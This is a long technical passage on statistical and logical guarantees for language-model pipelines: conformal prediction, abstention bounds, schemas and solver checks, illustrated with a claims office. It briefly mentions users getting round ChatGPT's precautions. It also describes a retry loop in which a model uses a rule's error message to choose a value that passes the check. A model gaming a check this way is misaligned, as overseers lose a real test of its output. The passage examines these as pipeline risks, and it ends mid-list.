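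A modest change in the inputs can greatly reduce a model's accuracy. Kong, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite results for SATNet, a neural network that solves Sudoku puzzles. It solved 98.3% of test puzzles that started with 31 to 42 digits, but only 3.2% of puzzles from another collection that had the same rules but started with 17 to 34 digits.

A new model version or prompt has its own failure rate, and the calculation doesn't connect it to the old one. Rerunning the office's stored claims on the new version is well worth doing, but if developers have adjusted the prompt until those claims come out right, the claims are no longer an independent sample. Methods such as conformal prediction can also derive bounds from past cases, but only under assumptions about how new cases relate to old ones.

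### The case for quantitative safety guarantees

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that testing alone is not enough for AI systems that could do serious harm. Testers may miss a fault, as they did with ChatGPT. Its developers evaluated it for months, and users found ways round its precautions within a day of its release. The researchers want developers to provide a quantitative guarantee built from three components:

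- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces evidence that anyone can audit, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of harm, or an estimate of that limit that becomes more reliable with more computation, rather than an absolute proof. The researchers compare this to bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

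An obvious objection is that nobody can supply the world model or the specification. To prove that the claims office never harms a patient, someone would have to model what happens after it refuses a taxi fare, including whether she can afford the next journey, whether a bus runs and how a missed appointment affects her health. If the model is wrong, a valid proof may have little to do with what happens to her. Someone would also have to define "harm". Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to formalise in general. They suggest using definitions for particular settings, or several specifications at once, and recommend that a world model err on the side of caution.

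A narrower guarantee avoids much of the problem. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' definition, the world model only has to cover effects that matter to the specification. If the office wants to guarantee that it never pays more than £200 on a claim or pays the same claim twice, it has to model its payment system but not buses or health. This approach seems right, but it gives up the broader guarantee that no patient comes to harm. The comparison with bridges also fits the narrower guarantee better, because engineers had equations for loads and materials, and nobody has similar equations for the contents of a letter.

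### Proofs about the surrounding software

For the £200 limit, the office doesn't need to describe the language model at all. It can put a small program between the model and the bank, and prove that

for every possible text y, if the program releases a payment after reading y, the payment is at most £200

The proof covers anything the model could write, so it still holds if the office changes the prompt or replaces the model, as long as every payment goes through the program. The program may be a few dozen lines long, and a programmer can specify its behaviour exactly, so it is far easier to prove things about than a network with billions of parameters.

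Kong and colleagues recommend combining neural networks with this kind of exact software when people can state the rules, checking an answer takes much less computation than finding one, and violations have serious consequences. They point out that accuracy is measured over many outputs, so even 99.9% accuracy doesn't guarantee that a given output is correct. A sound checker can determine whether that output obeys the stated rules.

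Their Sudoku example also shows where errors can remain. The system, NeurASP, uses a neural network to read the digits from an image and a logic program to solve the puzzle. The solution always obeys the rules for the digits that the network read, but if the network misreads a 1 as a 7, the logic program will solve the wrong puzzle. Similarly, the office's payment program can't detect whether the model misread a letter.

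## What do statistical guarantees promise?

The office's payment program can't detect a misread letter, but the office can measure how often the model misreads letters and set a threshold that limits how many errors get through. Conformal prediction is a widely used way to set this threshold with a mathematical guarantee. It requires past cases with known answers and a score for each case, but no knowledge of the language model's internals.

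### Split conformal prediction, step by step

Suppose the office wants software to list the possible dates of each journey, with the true date on the list at least 90% of the time. The permitted failure rate, written α, is 0.1. The simplest version of the method, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Officers collect n past letters and establish the true date of each journey. These letters are the calibration cases.
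2. Software gives each letter a score that is high when the model did badly. A common choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true date.
3. The software sorts the scores from smallest to largest and picks the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean "round up". This score is the threshold.
4. For a new letter, the software scores every candidate date in the same way and lists those with scores at or below the threshold.

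With 100 letters, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 101 × 0.9 = 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score. If that score is 0.60 (an invented figure), the list contains every date with a probability of at least 0.40. For the taxi claim, both 4 May (0.50) and 5 April (0.45) qualify, and an officer who sees two dates knows that somebody has to ask which is correct. With a threshold of 0.52, the list would contain only 4 May, and the officer would again not see the ambiguity.

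The guarantee is

P(the list contains the true answer) ≥ 1 − α

and this probability is called coverage. It depends on exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the new case could have arrived in any order with equal probability. Letters that the office picks at random from one unchanging stream satisfy this. Last year's letters and a letter from next month may not.

If the 101 cases are exchangeable and no two scores are equal, the new letter's score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 101. The true date is on the list whenever that rank is 91 or lower, which has a probability of 91/101, or 90.1%. The model's probabilities don't have to be accurate for this guarantee to hold, but a poor model will produce long lists.

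If the office asks for 99.9% coverage with the same 100 letters, it needs the score in position ⌈101 × 0.999⌉ = 101, but there are only 100 scores. The method then sets the threshold at infinity and lists every possible date, which satisfies the guarantee but doesn't narrow down the date. A finite threshold requires (n + 1)α to be at least 1, so at α = 0.001 the office needs at least 999 labelled letters. With exactly 999, the threshold is the largest score, so one unusual letter can determine it.

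The 90% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the office might have collected, but the office has only one. With 100 calibration cases, coverage varies from set to set with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, so an office that aims for 90% could easily end up with 87%.

### From lists of answers to filtered text

A list of candidate answers works for a date but not for a summary, because nobody can list every paragraph that might be right. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) proposes conformal factuality, which instead splits an answer into separate claims and removes the weakest until the rest meet a target for correctness.

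Each claim needs a score. The best-performing score in the tests was the number of times the claim appeared across five additional GPT-4 answers to the same question, counting each answer at most once. Suppose four claims appear in 5, 4, 2 and 1 of those answers, and only the one that appears twice is false. A cut-off that removes it must also remove the true claim that appears once.

For each calibration answer, the software finds the lowest cut-off such that only correct claims remain at that cut-off and at every stricter one. It then uses the same rank rule as before to choose one cut-off for future answers. If the cases are exchangeable, the probability that every claim remaining in a future answer is correct is at least 1 − α.

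Mohri and Hashimoto checked 50 GPT-4 answers by hand for each of three datasets. For biographies, the filter raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For questions people typed into Google, it raised that share by about 15 points by removing a quarter of the claims. For maths problems, it achieved a similar increase by removing a tenth. In a biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for example, the filter removed a birth date and a line about award nominations but kept his profession and newspaper.

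The guarantee would hold even if the scores were random, because the software would then remove more of the text. How much useful text remains therefore depends on how well the scores separate true claims from false ones.

A filter that only deletes claims can also cause semantic drift. An accurate summary of the clinic's letter might contain two claims, that the woman needs a taxi home and that this applies on days when the clinic sedates her. If the second claim scores lower, the filter may delete it and leave the first, which wrongly suggests that she always needs one. An officer who labels claims one at a time might well mark the first as correct, so the calibration data would count the misleading summary as a success.

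### Averages and groups

Suppose the office reaches its 90% target and a tenth of its letters are handwritten. Coverage could be 92% for typed letters and 72% for handwritten ones, since 0.9 × 92 + 0.1 × 72 = 90. The guarantee would still hold even if older claimants write more of their letters by hand and therefore bear more of the errors.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues measured such gaps in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026). They collected 300 long answers on each of eight subjects and compared four ways of setting the threshold, all aiming for 80% of answers to have no false claims left. The table shows results from three of these methods for two of the models, on the subjects where a single threshold gave the highest and lowest results.

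| Model and subject | One threshold for all | Adaptive threshold | Separate threshold per subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, inventions | 85.6% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| Mistral 7B, landmarks | 73.3% | 79.0% | 80.1% |
| Gemma-3 12B, movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% |
| Gemma-3 12B, artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% |

The adaptive method trains a small network on part of the labelled data to predict, from a question's embedding, how strict the threshold should be for similar questions. It then divides each score by that prediction and calibrates a single threshold on a different part of the data. Across the eight subjects, the average distance from the target fell from 3.6 to 0.9 points for Mistral and from 6.5 to 0.9 for Gemma, although results varied more between random splits of the data. The fourth method, which the table leaves out, adjusts the claim scores and requires each question's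 subject to be known. It missed the target by an average of 1.6 points for Mistral and 2.1 for Gemma.

The adaptive method still formally guarantees only average coverage. If the small network predicts badly, overall coverage stays at 80% but some subjects fall below it. A separate threshold for each group guarantees coverage for that group, provided that cases within it are exchangeable. The office then has to know which group a letter belongs to before it applies the threshold, and it needs enough labelled letters in every group. For 99.9% coverage, it needs at least 999 handwritten letters and 999 typed ones. The office can keep dividing the groups, but each guarantee is still an average over a group, so it doesn't guarantee coverage for any one claimant.

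The filter also removed most of the correct claims. At the 80% target, the adaptive method deleted between 79% and 92% of all claims, depending on the subject and model. With Mistral, it lost 82% of the correct claims and left an average of 3.7 claims per answer; with Gemma, it lost 81% and left 4.8. The single threshold lost about as many correct claims. Mohri and Hashimoto kept far more, but they used a stronger model and a different score, so the comparison doesn't show that the technique has got worse. An office using these smaller models would lose about four-fifths of the correct claims, and up to one answer in five could still contain a false one.

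### Withheld answers count as correct

Mohri and Hashimoto warned that filtering may leave an answer empty. The usual measure counts an empty answer as correct because it contains no false claims. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also reports the share of answers with at least one claim left and, among those, the share in which every claim is correct. The models had reference texts that contained the necessary information, so an empty answer was a failure rather than justified caution. At high targets, the filters kept only a small part of the true claims, whichever scoring method they used.

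The same issue arises when a pipeline withholds whole answers. Suppose the office has a guarantee that at most 5% of all claims will end in a wrong automatic decision, and its software refers half the claims to an officer. Of 1,000 claims, up to 50 may be wrong and 500 go out without review. All 50 errors may be among those 500, so the error rate among released decisions may be as high as 10%. In general,

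maximum error rate among released answers = (maximum error rate over all cases) / (answer rate)

At an answer rate of 20%, the same guarantee would allow 25% of released decisions to be wrong.

The office could also improve its error rate over all claims without any skill. If it referred half of its 10,000 claims at random, wrong automatic decisions would fall from 500 a year to about 250, but 5% of the released decisions would still be wrong. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) makes this point about hallucination rates and recommends reporting the answer rate together with the error rate among answered cases. (That paper, like many others, calls the answer rate "coverage", which is not the same as coverage in conformal prediction.)

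### Bounding errors among answered cases

Other risk-control methods directly bound the share of released answers that are wrong. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, start from any uncertainty score and a set of labelled calibration cases. For each of several thresholds fixed in advance, their method counts the calibration cases it would answer and the errors among them, then uses these counts to calculate an upper bound on the true error rate. Among the thresholds whose bound is below the target, it picks the one with the highest answer rate.

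The Clopper–Pearson bound, which extends the 3/n rule to samples that contain errors, suits this task well. Hoeffding's bound is simpler. For m answered cases, it adds √(ln(1/γ)/(2m)) to the observed error rate, where γ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. This margin does not shrink when the error rate is low.

Suppose the office wants at most 2% errors among released decisions, with 95% confidence, and tests ten thresholds. To keep the total chance of a mistake at 5%, each bound may fail with a probability of only 0.5%. If one threshold accepts 1,000 calibration claims, the bounds are:

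| Errors among the 1,000 | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.53% | 5.15% |
| 8 | 1.85% | 5.95% |
| 10 | 2.13% | 6.15% |

Under Clopper–Pearson, the threshold passes with 8 errors but fails with 10, even though the observed error rate is then only 1%. Under Hoeffding, it fails even with no errors. If no threshold passes, Dong and Shinnou's software reports that the target is unattainable, which is more useful than a threshold with no guarantee.

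The paper's theorem guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ (95% in this example), any threshold the method returns keeps the true error rate among answered cases within the target. The paper calls its assumption exchangeability, but the proof needs the stronger condition that cases are independent draws from the same distribution. The model and its settings must also stay fixed. The theorem doesn't cover the algorithm printed in the paper, because that algorithm takes its thresholds from the calibration scores and doesn't divide the 5% failure probability among them. An office should use the version with thresholds fixed in advance.

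*LEC* (2025) describes a less cautious method. On a set of common-sense questions with a 5% target, the average error rate among its accepted answers was 4.97% over 500 random splits of the data. The method can answer more questions than those based on confidence bounds, but because its average was so close to the limit, the error rate probably exceeded 5% in many of the splits. An office would calibrate its system on only one split, so the extra margin that confidence bounds provide may be worth having.

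*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) applies a Clopper–Pearson bound to the verdicts of a judge model. The system sends uncertain cases to a second mode of evaluation before abstaining, which raises the answer rate. The method needs access to the judge's internal scores, which many commercial services don't provide.

No choice of bound can rescue a model that makes too many errors. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of cases that any method must withhold. If μ is the model's error rate on all cases and α is the target among released answers, that share is

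(μ − α)/(1 − α)

whenever μ is above α. The formula describes the ideal in which every withheld case is an error. For the office, with μ at 5% and α at 2%, it gives 3.1%, or about 306 of the 10,000 claims. A real score will also withhold many sound claims. In Kotte's tests of picking out names in news text, a model with 72 billion parameters had an error rate of 24%, so reaching 10% meant withholding at least 15.6% of the texts. For a model with three billion parameters, the minimum was 35.6%.

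These numbers are for a score that ranks cases perfectly, and the bounds add a margin for small samples. Withholding more cases widens that margin, so an office that answers only the safest few claims will have very little evidence that those answers are safe. Under a bound in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), an error rate measured on 50 answered cases could be off by up to 19 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 1.9 points for 5,000 cases.

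### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

All these guarantees can fail if the cases in use differ from the calibration cases. Chen and colleagues calibrated filters for several small models on 50 examples written by GPT-4 rather than on the models' own answers. The share of fully correct answers often fell below the target, with the largest drop on maths problems. In another test, they replaced some true claims in the new answers with plausible false ones, and correctness fell sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data raised it again, but the filters then left many more answers empty.

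A possible remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), released in October 2025, presents such a method. The method embeds all the prompts and trains a classifier to distinguish calibration prompts from new ones. A calibration case that the classifier might easily mistake for a new one gets a high weight.

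Suppose the office's 100 calibration letters include 20 handwritten ones, but half of this month's letters are handwritten. The ideal weights would be 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for each handwritten letter and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for each typed letter. The weighted sample provides about as much information as 64 unweighted letters. The method also assigns extra weight to an infinitely high score, which makes the lists longer when the old data contain little relevant evidence.

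Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 1 − α minus a gap. The gap is small if prompts with similar embeddings have similar distributions of scores. The office can't check this without the true answers for the new letters, so it doesn't know how large the gap is. The method also needs a batch of the new letters, though not their answers. Weights can correct for a larger share of handwritten letters, but they won't help if clinics start using a familiar phrase in a new sense.

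They tested 16 models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects, calibrating on one subject and testing on another, for a total of 272 pairs. With ordinary conformal prediction and a 90% target, several models had coverage below 90% in more than half of the pairs. Weighting raised the median coverage for every model and made the worst failures rarer, but it also made the lists modestly longer. Some failures remained, and the researchers have not yet extended the method to free text.

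Coverage can also fail when the letters and the model stay the same. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) changed only the temperature and the precision at which the model's parameters are stored. Operators often reduce that precision to save memory. The researchers tested eight small models on four benchmarks, using the 12 combinations of four temperatures and three levels of precision.

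Temperature matters because it changes the scores. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives the true date a probability of 0.20 and a wrong date 0.80. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 0.06 and 0.94. The true date's score rises from 0.80 to 0.94, so a threshold of 0.85 from the earlier calibration would now exclude the true date from the list.

The table shows average coverage across the eight models, run at the lowest precision and a temperature of 0.5. The target was 90%.

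| Benchmark | Calibrated in the same setting | Average over the other 11 settings | Worst other setting | Calibrated on all settings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% | 68.6% |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% | 81.8% |
| DBpedia-14 | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% | 86.7% |

On the fourth benchmark, MobileActions, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target, but coverage in the worst setting fell short for six of the eight models. The loss was hard to predict. In a further test on DBpedia-14 that averaged over temperatures, coverage in the worst setting ranged from 22% for one model to 89% for another. Doula and Mühlhäuser tested only small models that chose from fixed sets of answers, so the losses for a large model that reads letters could be quite different.

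Their simplest remedy is to calibrate in every setting and use the highest threshold. This restored the target in nearly all cases, but again made the lists longer. An office that controls its own settings could instead fix them and recalibrate after any change, but one that rents a model from a provider may not learn that the precision has changed.

Kotte found similar failures among methods that bound errors in released answers. When thresholds set on one dataset were applied to another where the model's error rate was above the target, the error rate of the released answers exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers. Updating the threshold as results came in didn't prevent this, although it cut violations from 60% to 4% when the change was gradual.

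### What the claims office would have to do

The office would first have to define exactly what counts as an error, since a guarantee about wrong dates doesn't cover wrong recommendations. It would then take a random sample of recent claims, run them through the pipeline with the settings it intends to use, and have officers work out the right answers from the whole file. Some letters will be ambiguous, and an officer will have to write to those claimants, because leaving their claims out would make the sample easier than the real work.

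Any guarantee is about agreement with the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto did the checking themselves after finding extensive errors in crowd-workers' earlier labels. Rubashevskii and colleagues used labels from GPT-4o, which agreed well but not perfectly with people's labels on 40 claims.

The sample must be large enough for the chosen target. For a target of at most 2% errors among released decisions, the example above needed 1,000 accepted claims with no more than 9 errors. Kotte recommends first comparing the target with the model's error rate on all cases to check whether the target is feasible. If the office also wants guarantees for particular groups, such as handwritten letters or recommended refusals, it needs a sample of similar size for each.

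Once the system is running, the office will learn the right answers mainly for the claims it withholds, because officers decide those anyway. But the guarantee applies to the claims it releases, which nobody checks, so the office also has to audit a random sample of those. If a sample of 150 contains no errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 2% on the error rate among released claims. The office can detect changes in the answer rate or the mix of letters without labels, so these can provide an earlier warning.

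Frequent checking raises the chance that a guarantee fails at some point. If the office sets a new threshold every month and each has a 5% chance of breaking its guarantee, the chance that at least one fails during the year is about 46%, assuming the months are independent. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a bound on the error rate among answered cases over a moving window of recent data. Under its assumptions, the bound stays valid however often the office checks it, so the office could use it to decide when to intervene.

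The office should recalibrate whenever it changes the model, prompt, temperature, numerical precision or method of splitting text into claims. It should also recalibrate whenever audits or the mix of letters suggest that its old sample no longer represents the work. Until it has enough new labels, it has no guarantee for the changed system and would need to refer more claims to officers.

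## What can schemas, rules and logical proofs guarantee?

A deterministic check, unlike a statistical bound, gives a yes or no for each output. Kong and colleagues illustrate the difference with AKOrN, another neural network that solves Sudoku. On puzzles with fewer starting digits than its training puzzles had, AKOrN failed about one time in ten, even though it generated 4,096 candidate solutions per puzzle and chose among them by a vote. A short program can detect every broken rule in any finished grid.

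An office's rule about a claim usually covers only part of what makes the claim correct, unlike the rules of Sudoku, which cover everything that makes a grid correct.

### How constrained decoding enforces a schema

A schema lists the fields that a record must contain and the type of value that each field may hold. Constrained decoding enforces the schema while the model is writing. Software converts the schema into a grammar, which determines what text may come next at any point in the record. At each step, the software masks the tokens that the grammar forbids, which means setting their probability to zero, and rescales the rest:

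P′(i) = P(i) / Σ P(j)

Here i is an allowed token and the sum runs over all allowed tokens.

Suppose a man writes to the office that he took a bus to his physiotherapy appointment on 12 June, but doesn't mention the fare. The model produces this record:

| Field | Schema requires | Model writes | Letter gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of journey | A date | 2026-06-12 | 12 June |
| Means of travel | Bus, train, car or taxi | Bus | Bus |
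| Fare in pounds | A number | 3.80 | Nothing |

The record satisfies the schema, but the fare is invented, and the schema may have caused the invention. Suppose the model gave a probability of 0.90 to "null" (the usual code for an empty field) when it reached the fare, 0.04 to "3" and 0.06 to other digits. The schema allows only a number, so the software masks "null" and rescales the remaining 0.10 to 1, which raises the probability of "3" from 0.04 to 0.40. Without the mask, the model would probably have left the fare blank.

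The office can avoid this fault by allowing "null" in every field that a letter might not fill. It should also record whether a field is null or missing, since a null can mean that the letter gave no fare, while a missing field may mean that the model did not check for one.

Constrained decoding guarantees that every completed record has the required fields with the right types of value, as long as the software supports the schema and the model doesn't run out of tokens before finishing the record. The slowdown is now modest. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found that time per token increased by 5% to 27% on a current inference engine.

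### Valid form and correct content

Three sets of experiments from 2026 measured form and content separately. Verma used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests whether a model picks the right software function and fills in its arguments correctly. Verma gave each call one score for having a valid format and another for matching the expected call.

*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks, such as reading a receipt or a business card. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) also used small models. One experiment asked a model to turn a meeting request into a calendar entry, and a larger one used short problems in arithmetic, logic and similar subjects. In Ray's unconstrained condition, the prompt asked for the same kind of record, but nothing enforced the format.

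| Test | Valid form, unconstrained | Valid form, constrained | Correct content, unconstrained | Correct content, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verma: function calls, Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 100% | 52.0% | 57.5% |
| Verma: function calls, Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 55.5% | 55.5% |
| Chavan: 14 tasks, Llama-3.2-1B | 78.6% | 100% | 77.1% | 98.6% |
| Ray: calendar entries, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 91.5% | 48.0% |
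| Ray: short problems, three models | 61.5% | 100% | 19.7% | 11.0% |

The constraint made the output's form fully valid in every row, but its effect on content ranged from a gain of 21.5 points to a loss of 43.5 points.

In Verma's tests, the constraint raised Qwen3-8B's validity by 15.5 points but its correctness by only 5.5. Verma suggests that it fixed the format of some calls that were otherwise correct. Llama-3.1-8B and a third model, Mistral-7B, already produced valid calls every time, and the constraint did not improve their accuracy. Verma did not keep the list of test questions, so nobody can repeat the runs exactly.

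Chavan's small models gained more because many of their errors were errors of form. Two of them wrote a price as text, such as "$4.98", where the schema required a number. The mask forced them to write 4.98, which was correct. Other errors remained. When a task called for a web search and an email, Qwen3-0.6B requested only the search, and the schema accepted this output because it required at least one call. Llama-3.2-1B requested both and got full marks, although the body of its email was "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

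In Ray's calendar test, someone asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the constrained model produced a valid entry for a 180-minute meeting. Of its 104 errors in 200 entries, 102 involved only the duration. The schema required only that the duration be a whole number of at least 1, so calendar software would have accepted all of these wrong durations.

In the larger experiment, the constraint also made errors harder to detect. The share of outputs that were wrong but passed the schema check rose from 49.5% without the constraint to 88.9% with it. A pipeline that would stop at a broken record passes these wrong answers on to the next step. Some of the unconstrained models' right answers were in broken records that software couldn't use, so the rate of usable right answers was nearly the same without the constraint (12.0%) as with it (11.0%).

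### When the constraint does harm

Ray argues that a small model has little spare capacity, so keeping to a format competes with solving the problem. This fits the arithmetic questions, where accuracy fell from 32.2% to 5.3% under a schema that had room for the answer but not the working. It explains the calendar result less well, because that task was mostly copying and the unconstrained model was also told to return only JSON, the standard text format for such records. The constraint didn't harm every small model either, since SmolLM2-1.7B, one of those Ray tested, did better with it.

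Verma found similar variation on school maths problems when every model was asked for JSON, with and without the constraint. Turning the constraint on lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 93.9% for Qwen3-8B, but from 80.5% to 55.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. An office can't infer the effect on its own model from these results, so it needs to run the same claims with and without the constraint and compare the contents of the outputs.

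One remedy is to let the model solve the problem in ordinary text and then put the answer into the required form. In a small study of four models, Ray found that this raised accuracy to 40.7%, from 26.8% when the models wrote the answer directly under the constraint. However, it adds a step, and if a model does the reformatting, that model can change the answer.

Constrained decoding can fail on large schemas. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from late 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on extracting records from 35 PDF documents. The models produced a valid record in 107 of 210 attempts (51%) when the schema was only part of the prompt, but in just 77 (37%) when the researchers used the providers' structured-output modes, which use constrained decoding.

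The schema for CVs accounts for most of the drop. Providers support only some features of the schema language, and all three rejected this schema, although the models had produced 26 valid CV records from the prompt alone. Neither method produced any valid records for company financial reports, whose schema had 369 fields.

The effect on accuracy was mixed. On credit agreements, GPT-5's share of correct fields fell from 86.9% to 70.0%, while on research papers GPT-5.2's rose from 6.2% to 51.0%. The claims office's form is short, closer to the 13 fields for credit agreements than to the 369 fields, so schema rejection is unlikely to be its main problem. A rejected schema also causes less trouble than an invented fare, because the office learns of the rejection at once.

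### Rules that test values

Most schemas test each field by itself. A rule can compare a field with other fields, with a database or with the source text.

| Rule | What a pass proves | Example of an error that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Total | The listed fares add up to the amount claimed | The model swaps the fares of two journeys |
| Range | The fare is between £0 and £200 | The model reads £46 as £64 |
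| Database lookup | The database holds a receipt with this number | The receipt belongs to another passenger |
| Exact quotation | The quoted words appear in the letter | The quotation stops just before a condition |

A total is a useful check only if it doesn't depend on the model's reading of the fares. If a claimant lists fares of £12, £15 and £19 and claims a total of £46, a model that misreads £15 as £16 gets a sum of £47, and the rule catches the error. If the model instead fills in the total by adding up the fares it read, the two will agree even if it misread them.

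The strength of a lookup depends on how many details it compares. Suppose a taxi firm numbers its receipts from 00000 to 99999 and has issued 60,000 of them (the figures are invented). If the model makes up a number at random, a lookup that checks only whether the number exists will accept it 60% of the time. If 20 of those receipts are for £46 on 4 May, a lookup that also compares the fare and the date will accept it 0.02% of the time. The stricter lookup would also reject the woman's genuine receipt if she had travelled on 5 April, but this false reject would help the office by drawing attention to the date.

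To test a quotation, software searches the source for the same sequence of characters. The clinic's letter contains the sentence "She needs a taxi home on days when we sedate her". If the model quotes "She needs a taxi home", the search succeeds even though the quotation omits the condition. Requiring whole sentences would fix this case, but another clinic might put the condition in the next sentence. A person or a judge model has to check whether the quoted words support the model's conclusion, because that depends on what the words mean.

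Quotation checks also produce false rejects when a scanner misreads a character or a line break splits a phrase, so software usually ignores small differences in spacing and capitals. Ignoring too much can make different values match. Chavan's scoring program disregards full stops and commas, which is sensible for company names, but the same rule would make fares of £4.60 and £460 match.

For some fields, the office can avoid the problem by not asking the model for the value. Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a prototype that turned industrial shift logs into structured summaries. Every output was valid JSON, but none had content in all the required sections. The engineers checked each output field and marked the values that already existed in the input. Software now copies those values, such as times and severity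 ratings, and the model only classifies and places the entries. If the model returns a different value for a copied field, the software keeps the original and logs the discrepancy.

This raised the share of complete summaries from none to 47%. The remaining failures all came from shifts where the operator had recorded no problems. The engineers then had the software write an entry for these shifts stating what it had examined and that it had found nothing, which raised the share to 100%. They used only 15 synthetic logs, and the 100% measures whether the sections have content, not whether the model classified the entries correctly.

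In the claims office, the computer system already holds the claimant's reference number and the date a letter arrived, so software can copy them. The date of the journey is only in the letter, so something has to read the letter to find it.

### How a retry can defeat a rule

When a record fails a check, many pipelines send the error message back to the model and ask for a corrected version. This works well for a missing bracket. Ray points out that such retries don't help with wrong answers in a valid record, since a valid record produces no error message.

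A retry can do harm when the rule is about values. Suppose the office's model had read 04/05/2026 as 5 April. The software counts 106 days from the journey to the claim's arrival, rejects the record, and sends the model an error message with the 90-day limit. The date in the letter could equally mean 4 May, so the model can change the record to 4 May. The record then passes at 77 days, but the rule no longer tests the date, because the model used the rule to choose it.

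Repeated attempts also weaken a check by chance alone. If a rule accepts an invented value with probability a, and each attempt is an independent guess, the chance that at least one of k attempts passes is

1 − (1 − a)ᵏ

Some receipt numbers end in a check digit, which software calculates from the other digits. An invented number has a one-in-ten chance of ending in the right digit, so the chance that at least one of five attempts passes is 41%. If an error message reveals the expected digit, a later attempt is nearly certain to pass.

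There is little direct evidence of how often this happens in working pipelines, but the risk is easy to reduce. The office can let the model retry after errors of form and send any failure of a rule about facts to an officer, along with the model's first value. If the office wants the model to retry those too, the rule should check the new value against a source the model can't change, such as the taxi firm's database.

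### Testing a decision against a policy

A rule about a single value is easy to write as a line of code. When a policy has dozens of interacting conditions, it helps to write the whole policy in logic and use a solver to work out what follows. A solver is a program that searches for values that make a set of formulas true, or proves that no such values exist.

The office's earlier specification stated only what must be true if it pays for a taxi. Adding the reverse, that it pays whenever those conditions hold, gives

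pay ↔ (0 ≤ d ≤ 90) ∧ r ∧ c

where d is the number of days between the journey and the claim, r means that a receipt shows the fare, and c means that a clinic confirms the need for a taxi. The symbol ∧ means "and", and ↔ means "if and only if".

To prove that the office should pay, the solver takes the facts and the policy, adds the statement "not pay", and searches for a way to make everything true at once. According to the model's record, d is 77 and both r and c are true. All three conditions hold, so the policy makes "pay" true, which contradicts "not pay". No solution exists, and that proves "pay". The office should run the search again with "pay" in place of "not pay", because the pair of results distinguishes four situations:

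| Facts | Can "not pay" be true? | Can "pay" be true? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| d = 77, r and c true | No | Yes | Pay |
| d = 106, r and c true | Yes | No | Refuse |
| d = 77 or 106, r and c unsettled | Yes | Yes | Refer to an officer |
| d = 77 and d = 106 | No | No | The facts contradict each other |

The third row represents what the woman's file establishes. The clinic's sentence would be encoded as s → c, meaning that if the clinic sedated her that day (s), it confirms the taxi (c). The file doesn't show whether s is true, so c remains undetermined. If the model had given the solver the condition, the uncertainty about the date and the lack of a receipt, the solver would have referred the claim.

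The fourth row could arise if the model wrote one date in the record and the other in the summary. A solver can prove anything from contradictory facts, so a pipeline that ran only the first search would find a proof that it should pay.

For any row, the proof shows that the decision follows from the formulas and the facts. The decision on the claim can still be wrong if a fact is false (such as the invented receipt number), the policy is incomplete, or translating the policy into logic changed its meaning.

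Incomplete rules are harder to notice. Suppose the office does not normally refund taxis for patients who turned down the hospital's free minibus, but nobody wrote that rule into the policy. The solver will correctly prove that the office should pay for such a patient's taxi. Under the written policy, the office also pays for a taxi "if" three conditions hold, which most readers take to mean "only if" as well. A literal translation would leave out the "only if". The solver could then never prove that the office should refuse a claim without a receipt, because the formula gives no consequence for a missing one.

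### Checking the translation

An office that uses a logical policy has to translate both the policy and the facts of each claim into logic. It translates the policy once, and people can take their time reviewing the result, but it has to translate the facts for every claim, usually with a language model and without review.

Ambiguity makes both harder. "A clinic must confirm every journey" has at least two readings:

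- ∃k ∀j Confirms(k, j): a single clinic confirms all the journeys.
- ∀j ∃k Confirms(k, j): each journey has some clinic that confirms it.

Here ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". A claimant whose journeys were split between two hospitals could satisfy the second reading but fail the first. *FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) cites an audit of existing collections of such translations that found more than one legitimate reading in up to 48% of the sentences.

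Their system checks a language model's translation without relying on another language model for the verdict:

1. The model translates an English sentence into a formula.
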